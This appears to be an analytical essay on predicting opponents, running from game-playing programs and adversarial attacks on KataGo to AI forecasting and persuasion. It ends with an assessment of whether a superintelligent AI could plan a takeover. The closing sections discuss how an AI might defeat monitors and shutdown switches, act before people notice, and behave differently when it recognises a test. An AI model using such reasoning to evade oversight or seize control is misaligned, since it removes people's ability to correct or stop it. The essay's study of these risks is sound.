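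A better test would be to keep the model and its instructions unchanged, record what it predicts a government will do, and compare those predictions with what the government later does. The predictions would have to beat human analysts and simple rules, such as always predicting that the government will back down. Testing on past crises would be quicker, but the model may have read how they ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Future crises avoid that problem, but they are rare, and by the time enough of them have occurred, both the model and the government will probably have been replaced.

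In the meantime, designers will mostly have to rely on expert opinion to judge realism, and it is least reliable when the experts share a mistaken view. In September 2023, many Israeli intelligence officers would probably have found a simulated Hamas realistic if it had bargained over economic relief and avoided a large war. They might have treated a simulated attack by thousands of men, crossing the fence at dozens of points, as an error in the program.

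## How programs have fared against human players

Scored games test a program more rigorously than expert opinion does, because the program has to beat people who are trying to win. Some programs have done this by predicting what a person will do and playing the best reply. Others have approximated an equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game protects them against any opponent, so they have little need to predict their opponent's moves.

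### Machines that look for habits

Programs can predict people's moves in simple games because people are bad at behaving randomly. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, some studies of rock-paper-scissors find that people slightly favour rock, while other studies do not. Researchers have also looked for habits that depend on the last result, such as repeating a move that won and changing one that lost.

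In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, built machines to exploit such habits. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes one that David Hagelbarger made from telephone relays to play matching pennies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler one. In a 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), he explains that it looked for patterns in the player's behaviour and recorded them. One such pattern was what the player did after he had won, made the same choice again and won again. If he had done the same thing the last two times this happened, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. A player who knew this rule and kept track of the machine's memory could work out its predictions and beat it.

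*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that used the same idea with more memory. It combined five or ten simple predictors. The first predicted the player's next move from his last one, the second from his last two, and so on, by counting what he had done after the same moves earlier. Before every round, the program switched to whichever predictor had scored best over the last five or ten rounds. The researchers paid 52 students according to their results over 300 rounds, and the students knew they were playing a program. It beat more than 95 per cent of them.

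Against the 11 students who faced the ten-predictor version, the program won an average of about 36 more rounds than it lost. Against someone who chose moves by rolling a die, its lead would average zero and would stay below about 28 rounds in nearly every match. The students' preference for rock explains little of the program's lead. The 52 students played rock about 107 times each and scissors about 97 times, so an opponent who always chose paper would have led by only nine or ten rounds. The rest of the lead came from patterns in the order of their moves. The students were predictable even though they had a reason not to be. But the best predictor varied a lot from student to student, so the program had to learn each person's habits from scratch.

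### Chess moves and laboratory choices

Chess programs normally look for the best move. Maia, a set of nine neural networks, predicts the move that a player of a given strength would make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that each network learned from people's games at one skill level. Accuracy was lowest when the network trained on the strongest of these players predicted the moves of the weakest. It was still right 46 per cent of the time, which matched the best result at any level from the ordinary chess programs Stockfish and Leela. That is far better than guessing among the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position. Searching ahead, which makes chess programs strong, tended to make Maia's predictions worse.

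A 46 per cent success rate is less useful for predicting a whole sequence of moves. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting five moves in a row is about 2 per cent. Programs can probably do better. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a gain of 25 per cent over Maia from a method that also represents how players think.

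A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one network to predict the moves of players of different strengths. It was tested on games from months left out of its training, so many of the positions were new to it. However, the rules and the website were the same, and the players were trying to beat each other, not to surprise Maia. Trying to win limits how unpredictable they can be, because an odd chess move made to confuse a forecaster usually weakens the player's own position, whereas choosing at random in matching pennies does not put a player at a disadvantage.

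Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur to predict human choices much more broadly. They further trained a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants. They report that Centaur predicts the choices of people left out of the training data better than psychologists' existing models do, and that it still predicts well when experimenters change the story or structure of a task.

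*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's results on one of these experiments, the two-step task. Participants make pairs of choices to earn rewards, and they can either plan using their knowledge of how the task works or repeat what earned a reward last time. Centaur's mean negative log-likelihood of 0.51 is equivalent to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The group is easier to match than the individual, and when Centaur performs the task itself over many runs, its mixture of planning and repetition resembles the mixture found among people.

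*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism for how people think. The critics expect that Centaur would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. This is a serious objection to it as a theory of the mind. It may also matter to a planner who only wants accurate forecasts, because without a mechanism it is hard to tell when the forecasts will stop working. Lucas made the same complaint about economic equations. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on changed tasks, but people in psychology experiments seldom have a reason to mislead whoever is predicting them.

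### Bluffing at the right rate

Poker programs avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose the pot holds $100 and Ann can bet another $100. Her hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. If she bets, Bob can give up the pot or call, matching her bet to see her hand. In equilibrium, Ann always bets with the good hand and bluffs half the time with the worthless one, so a third of her bets are bluffs. Bob risks $100 to win $200 when he calls, so he gains nothing by calling more or less often. He should call half the time, which makes bluffing no better for Ann than giving up. She wins $75 on average, against $50 if she never bets, and she doesn't need to know whether Bob is timid or reckless.

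A full game of poker has far too many situations to solve by hand. In a common method, counterfactual regret minimisation, a program plays against itself. At each decision it applies a no-regret rule, choosing more often the options that would have done better so far. If one copy bluffs too much, the other learns to call more, which makes bluffing less profitable. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these changing strategies approaches an equilibrium.

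Programs built on this approach have beaten top professionals at Texas hold'em. Libratus won at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus won at the six-player game in 2019. The minimax guarantee doesn't cover six players, so Pluribus's success had to be shown in actual play.

### Stratego

Poker has relatively little hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has two private cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands, and a program can track the probability of each. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so the methods that worked in poker are impractical.

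Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash to approach an equilibrium by playing against itself, without searching ahead. The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer* reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people. That put it among the top three players on the website Gravon, according to DeepMind (2022), which developed the program, but the best human players were still stronger.

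*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that overtook human players at Stratego. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could study its play between games and look for a weakness. He lost 15 games, drew four and won one. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

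Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash needed. Learning in such games can cycle or become chaotic, much as in Sato's model of rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, the researchers had the program start with fairly random play and large adjustments to its strategy, then gradually reduced both.

During a game, Ataraxos generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, simulates each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out well. It models the opponent as a copy of itself, estimating which pieces it would probably have in those places if it had made the opponent's moves. It beat Niemeijer even though he didn't play like Ataraxos, which suggests that the model doesn't have to fit the person closely if the strategy is sound.

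The same approach works in a faster game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a week on the online strategy game Generals.io. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

Training a program only with copies of itself works less well when players need to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, partners see each other's cards but not their own, and may give only limited hints. "This card is red" might mean "play it" in one group and "keep it" in another. Two copies of a program can agree on either meaning during training, but a human partner who uses the other convention will misunderstand the hint.

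Diplomacy combines this problem with conflict. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and all move at once. An attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to a rival. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, but they can still signal, for example by supporting a neighbour who hasn't asked for help. The game has many equilibria, and a program trained by self-play may settle on one that human players don't use.

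*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which programs trained without human data played poorly with people, or with programs that imitate people, in both Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy. It adds that in a game with free conversation, such a program would almost certainly not learn to speak English.

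Their remedy builds on a method called piKL, which starts from a model of how often people choose each move and then favours moves that seem more valuable. The probability of a move is proportional to

(how often people play it) × e^(value / λ),

where λ sets how closely the program sticks to human habits. Suppose people in a certain position support a neighbour 80 per cent of the time and attack him 20 per cent, and attacking is worth one point more. With λ at 1, the program attacks about 40 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.25, it attacks 93 per cent of the time, and with a very large λ it simply imitates people.

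In many games, piKL predicts people's moves better than pure imitation does. Maia's predictions got worse with search because its search was unrestrained and found moves that people would miss, whereas piKL keeps its planning close to human habits.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered two programs trained in this way in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a related program from Meta, negotiated in English using a language model trained on human players' messages. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league in 2022. These results against people playing for their own advantage are impressive, but the programs had learned from records of many earlier games of Diplomacy. A government facing an unfamiliar enemy has no comparable records of that enemy's conventions.

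### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has no hidden pieces and needs no cooperation, so it ought to suit self-play particularly well. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

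An adversarial program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from them. When the program searched ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies in any position, an advantage that generals don't have against their opponents.

The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

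This adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo considered 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo considered ten million. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, who did not fall for its trick. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo and amateurs beat the adversary.

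Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program, and won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The computer search was important because people had used KataGo for years without finding this weakness. Once the search had revealed the method, a person could carry it out.

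### Repairing the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each one. KataGo's developers had introduced the first when they began including positions from the ring attack in its practice games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was the cause of its weakness.

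| Defence | Games won by earlier adversaries | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 42% |
| Different neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The results for the new adversaries come from games against programs that considered 65,536 positions per move. All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack that differed in ways a human player would hardly notice and could easily handle. The defended programs had learned to stop particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea.

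The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version considered 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it considered 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest letting the program update itself while an attacker is looking for a weakness, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

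KataGo has improved since then. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo's new transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Tseng's tests predate these networks, but his own transformer was also vulnerable, so switching to transformers may not have removed the weakness.

A person can also beat KataGo without such a trick, given a large enough head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He lost the first badly and won the second by four and a half points, according to the Chinese report *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo!* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). Kwon reports in the Korean article *Shin's Move Beyond AI* (2026) that he won the third by eleven and a half. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not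 compute during his turns. In the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He protected his lead by simplifying the game, so he did not have to predict KataGo's best moves in a complicated one.

### From games to wars

Sokota and colleagues say that their methods suit problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Stratego's rules define the game completely, so a program that follows them simulates it perfectly. War has no complete set of rules, so a program trained on millions of simulated wars would learn to win under the simulator's assumptions, including the wrong ones. For example, a program trained on the American wargames of the 1930s would have had no reason to protect its ships against lucky hits.

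The aims in these games are also fixed. Niemeijer wanted to capture the flag, and he couldn't offer terms, bring in an ally or decide that the flag wasn't worth the losses. Even in Diplomacy, where alliances matter, the players know what counts as winning. A government, however, may change its aims during a war, and its enemy may not know what they were at the start.

Programs also get far more practice than people. Someone who played ten games of Stratego a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, roughly a thousandth of the number Ataraxos played in training. The rock-paper-scissors program had up to 300 rounds to learn a student's habits, and the adversaries that beat KataGo could lose as often as necessary while they searched for a weakness. An army can rehearse, but not against the real enemy, and a lost battle may leave it without the means to try again. It also has no copy of its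 enemy to practise on, which gives the enemy some protection from the kind of search that defeated KataGo. But Pelrine's method worked against Leela Zero as well, so an army may still find a weakness by studying a similar opponent.

A strategy that is best on average can still fail on the one occasion that matters. The Generals.io program is clearly better than the human it played, winning 189 of their 256 games, but it lost about a quarter of them. Those losses hardly matter over 256 games, but a government that fought a single war with the same odds would have a one-in-four chance of defeat.

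## Would a more intelligent planner overcome the difficulty?

A better strategist would lose less often, and some writers think an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than any human would hardly lose at all. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several "cognitive superpowers" that such an AI might develop. One was strategising, which Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), describe as the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. Bostrom expected strategising to also help an AI overcome intelligent opponents.

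In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. They argue that people would lose a conflict with a much more intelligent AI, even though nobody can say how it would win. Similarly, an amateur playing a strong chess program can safely predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the program's moves.

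One way for the AI to win would be to simulate its human opponents and choose a plan that beats them. To show that this would work, someone would have to establish four premises:

1. People behave regularly enough for a planner to model them.
2. A much more intelligent planner would have a much better model.
3. People would not make themselves unpredictable again.
4. The errors left in the model would be small enough for the plan to succeed.

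If any of these is false, the argument fails, although the AI might still win in some other way.

### How regular people are

People are clearly predictable in some respects. Simple programs beat most students at rock-paper-scissors, and the chess program Maia correctly predicted nearly half of the moves in amateur games. But *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a planner with unlimited computing power may face a low limit on how accurately it can predict. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure an atom, and chaos can magnify even that uncertainty until it changes events we can see. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so some human behaviour may be impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate.

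Heninger and Johnson admit that much of this is unsettled. Neurons behave non-chaotically in some conditions, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty or damps it out before it affects what a person does. The averages of a chaotic system may also be predictable, unless they too change unpredictably.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that an AI asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. This seems right for some problems. A robber can't predict what his victim will say, but he can be fairly sure that the victim will hand over the wallet. Chaos in the brain would rule out some plans but not others, so the planner needs one that depends only on the predictable parts of people's behaviour. Whether such a plan exists depends on the planner's goal.

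### Long horizons

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people at processing information, but they doubt that this would help much with long-term strategy. A sophisticated model can easily beat a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but neither is much use for a particular day next year. They expect the same in politics and business, where many people interact over long periods. AI would then have its greatest advantage in work that others can judge soon after it is done, such as software or bridge design, and its smallest in running a company or a country.

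Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, companies would choose their leaders from the top one in a thousand.

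This is weak evidence about an AI. Medical schools select students by exam results, and company boards don't choose chief executives that way. The differences among these men are also tiny compared with the gap Bostrom had in mind. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. But the AI would have to recognise that strategy before trying it, which it could not do if the outcome lay too far ahead to predict.

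### AI forecasters against professionals

Forecasting contests test more directly whether AI can model the world better than people can. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple tools. They think chance limits accuracy and good human forecasters are already close to that limit. Contest results are a better guide to whether this prediction will hold than the claim in a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that the essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true.

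Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each contest. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
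| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 contests is small enough to be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It scores forecasts by their squared error, so someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best models' error fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level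 with the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these systems are competing with human forecasts made in 2024, and the institute acknowledges this weakness. For some questions, the test also shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, so a system could score well on those questions by copying it. The Metaculus contests are more convincing because the professionals competed at the same time as the bots. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people. He has changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

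Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore not failed yet, since AI has roughly caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. But AI closed the gap so quickly that it would be unwise to assume it will stop there.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) estimates how much better AI forecasting might get, using the example of an event that will happen but to which a prediction market gives even odds. If the best possible AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improve on simple statistical models, it would give the event a 54 per cent chance on average. If it improves on them by as much as chess programs have improved on human players, the figure would be 62 per cent. These are guesses by analogy, but they illustrate how an AI could be easily the best forecaster in the world and still be surprised fairly often.

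The contests also leave out the main difficulty with opponents, which is that they change their behavior in response to what the planner does. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Tesla does not change its deliveries in response to a bot's forecast.

### What thinking cannot supply

A planner also needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we blockade the port, will they negotiate?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

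Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose that cities usually surrender after receiving an ultimatum. This may be because attackers send ultimatums mostly to cities that are already weak, in which case sending one to a strong city would achieve little. To measure the effect of an ultimatum, a researcher would have to change only whether the city receives one. Nobody can rerun a real war this way, so the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what happens.

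Some mistakes about opponents do come from poor reasoning. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), had an AI forecaster answer 1,417 questions, then asked human experts to examine 130 of its weakest forecasts. The experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them. The most important kinds were misjudging what political and business leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said.

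In one case, a union of Nigerian university staff began a two-week warning strike in October 2025, and its president said the next phase would be "total". The AI estimated a 72 per cent chance that the union would call a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. The president had also said the union would meet after the two weeks to decide what to do. The AI noticed this but left it out of its final reasoning. A more accurate forecasting system gave 30 per cent, partly because the two sides had made progress on five of the seven demands and the universities would close for Christmas. The union suspended its strike and signed an agreement in December.

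Better reasoning cut the estimate by more than half, but it could not reveal the union's decision because the union had not yet made one. A plan that required the universities to stay open would still have had what looked like a three-in-ten chance of failing.

In other cases the opponent has already decided but keeps the decision secret. A general may have chosen his landing place, but even a very intelligent planner can't work out which it is if the available evidence fits two beaches equally well. An AI could read far more intercepted messages than a human staff, but its success would then depend on access to those messages as well as intelligence.

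Reactions to unprecedented events are also hard to predict because nobody has a record to learn from. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, before the end of the year, and it did. An attempt by an AI to seize power would also be unprecedented. The AI could study coups and invasions, but it would have to guess how similar people's reactions would be.

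### Changing minds instead of predicting them

A planner that can influence people's decisions has less need to predict them. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that a planner could do this, and compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more narrowly that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

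In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British participants' views on political issues in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. On a 100-point scale, they moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

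These results are strong evidence against Barak and Edelman's scepticism, but weaker evidence that the AI had a better model of the people it was talking to. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual, although studies of tailoring have produced conflicting results. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that very small models, with extra training, can be as persuasive as huge ones. Much of the AI's success seems to come from supplying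 a lot of information quickly.

AI can also persuade people to act. In two experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity. But signing a petition takes little effort, and people often give to charity without any pressure. Neither study tested whether an AI could talk someone into doing himself serious harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is unresolved.

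Such persuasion is more useful when the planner can choose whom to persuade. Suppose it has an independent 48 per cent chance of persuading each opponent. A plan that needs three particular opponents to change their minds will succeed 11 per cent of the time, but one that needs any three out of ten will succeed 93 per cent of the time. A plan to win an election can use whichever voters respond, while a plan to obtain a launch code may depend on two particular officers.

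### Becoming unpredictable again

People who know that an AI is modelling them can try to make the model useless. One way is to choose at random, as in matching pennies. Suppose an AI is secretly building something at one of ten sites, and inspectors visit one site each night. The AI can work around the inspectors if they follow a timetable, but if they roll a ten-sided die every evening to choose the site, it has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty nights without a visit.

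Choosing at random helps only with decisions that people are willing to leave to chance, and no government would decide whether to surrender that way. If inspectors choose sites at random, the AI may learn their choice before they set out, or build somewhere they never go. Equilibrium strategies protect a player against every move in the game, but people may not know all of the AI's moves. Posting sentries at random along a town's walls, for example, would not protect it against aircraft.

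Secrecy has similar limits. People can keep their plans off any computer the AI might read, but this makes it harder for them to work together, and the AI may still infer the plans.

Commitments can constrain an AI even though they make people more predictable. An operator could install a switch that cuts an AI's power whenever two monitoring systems stop reporting, and give nobody the authority to override it. The AI would know exactly what the switch will do, but it could not prevent the shutdown by persuasion. The operator has to choose the right trigger, since an AI that knows the rule can keep both monitors running and act in ways they don't detect.

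People are more likely to have all these defences in place if they know they have an opponent. An AI that had been helpful for years might leave them as confident as Israel was about Hamas.

The AI might also be able to model people who cannot model it. If people could not follow its reasoning at all, it might always be able to stay one step ahead of them in the regress of "he thinks that I think". Foster and Young's theorem does not rule this out, because it excludes only the case where both players learn to predict each other.

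The programs that beat KataGo had copies of it to practise on, and an AI's developers have the same advantage. They can put copies of the AI in thousands of invented situations, reset them each time and examine their internal workings, whereas the AI has no copies of its developers. However, an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as the language models in Chupilkin's experiment did when he mentioned one.

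### Advisers for the human side

Barak and Edelman's main answer to this imbalance is that people will have AI too. They imagine a company run by an AI competing with one that has a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any, because AI is most useful for short-term tasks and both companies would have it for those. The human-run company's AI would need no long-term goals of its own, so it would have no goal of taking over. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

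In chess, teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, as Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the self-taught program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer helps. War and politics are less well defined than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer.

The persuasion experiments included a partial test of what people can learn from an AI opponent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which could easily be chance. They could not consult the AI during the conversations, so people who could might do better.

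People would also have to trust their adviser. One of Barak and Edelman's readers objected that good engineers and scientists plan years ahead too. If an AI needs long-term goals to do such work well, an adviser may not be as harmless as Barak and Edelman assume. An adviser built the same way as the hostile planner might even share its aims.

### Twenty predictions in a row

Even a very good model may not be good enough for a long plan. Suppose that each step works only if the planner correctly predicts what people will do, and that the prediction errors are independent. The table shows how often the whole plan succeeds.

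| Accuracy of each prediction | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Raising a planner's accuracy at each step from 95 to 99 per cent more than doubles its chance of completing a twenty-step plan, so a small improvement in prediction can help a lot. But a 90 per cent chance of completing the plan would require about 99.5 per cent accuracy at each step, and the planner would probably do better to find a shorter plan.

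Errors in a real plan would not be independent. If the only risk is a 5 per cent chance that the planner has misunderstood what a government wants, the plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time however many steps it has. But people may start to resist once they notice the plan. If they notice after ten steps and the planner's accuracy on each step then falls from 95 to 80 per cent, its chance of completing all twenty steps is only about 6 per cent.

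The number of possible sequences of replies also grows quickly. If people can answer each move in five ways, ten exchanges can follow 5¹⁰ paths, or about 9.8 million. A computer can easily list them all. Alexander makes a similar point about forecasting, where an AI could consider the thousand or so combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions with little extra computation. It is much harder to estimate how likely each reply is, or to think of a sixth reply that nobody listed.

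### Winning without accurate predictions

These calculations assume that one wrong prediction ruins the plan. A planner that can correct its course does much better. If it can notice that a step has failed and retry it once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and all twenty succeed 95 per cent of the time. If it looks two exchanges ahead and reconsiders after every reply, it also has fewer paths to examine, with 25 at each of ten moves, or 250 in total.

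A planner can also limit its opponents' options. If an opponent has two possible replies instead of five, ten exchanges have only 1,024 paths. For example, a company that buys the whole supply of a component doesn't need to guess which product its rival would have made with it.

The planner can also act before anyone responds, which is why Luttwak valued surprise. An AI that completed ten steps before people noticed would only have to predict their ordinary behaviour during those steps, which its records would describe best. Acting unnoticed would be easier with software than with a plan that needed new factories, which take months to build and are hard to hide.

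The chess comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares use fits these methods well. A strong program doesn't need to predict an amateur's moves, because it can respond to each one and gradually leave the amateur with no good options. This is a serious objection to the view that people must be safe because they are unpredictable. But the program has complete information about the board, and the amateur can't add pieces or switch the program off. A large enough head start can also outweigh a difference in skill, as it did when Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo at Go. People would control the power stations and the armies at the start of a conflict with an AI, unless they had already handed over that control.

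A planner can correct course only if a failed step leaves it free to try again. An AI that openly tries to disable the people who can shut it down will not regain their trust if it fails. Suppose its plan has twenty steps, and all but this one allow a second attempt. If the irreversible step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 91 per cent chance. If the step depends on how governments react to something they have never seen, and has only a 70 per cent chance, the whole plan has a 67 per cent chance. Perfect predictions at the other nineteen steps would raise that only to 70 per cent. The AI could wait for better odds, but while it waited, people might discover what it was doing or replace it with a newer system.
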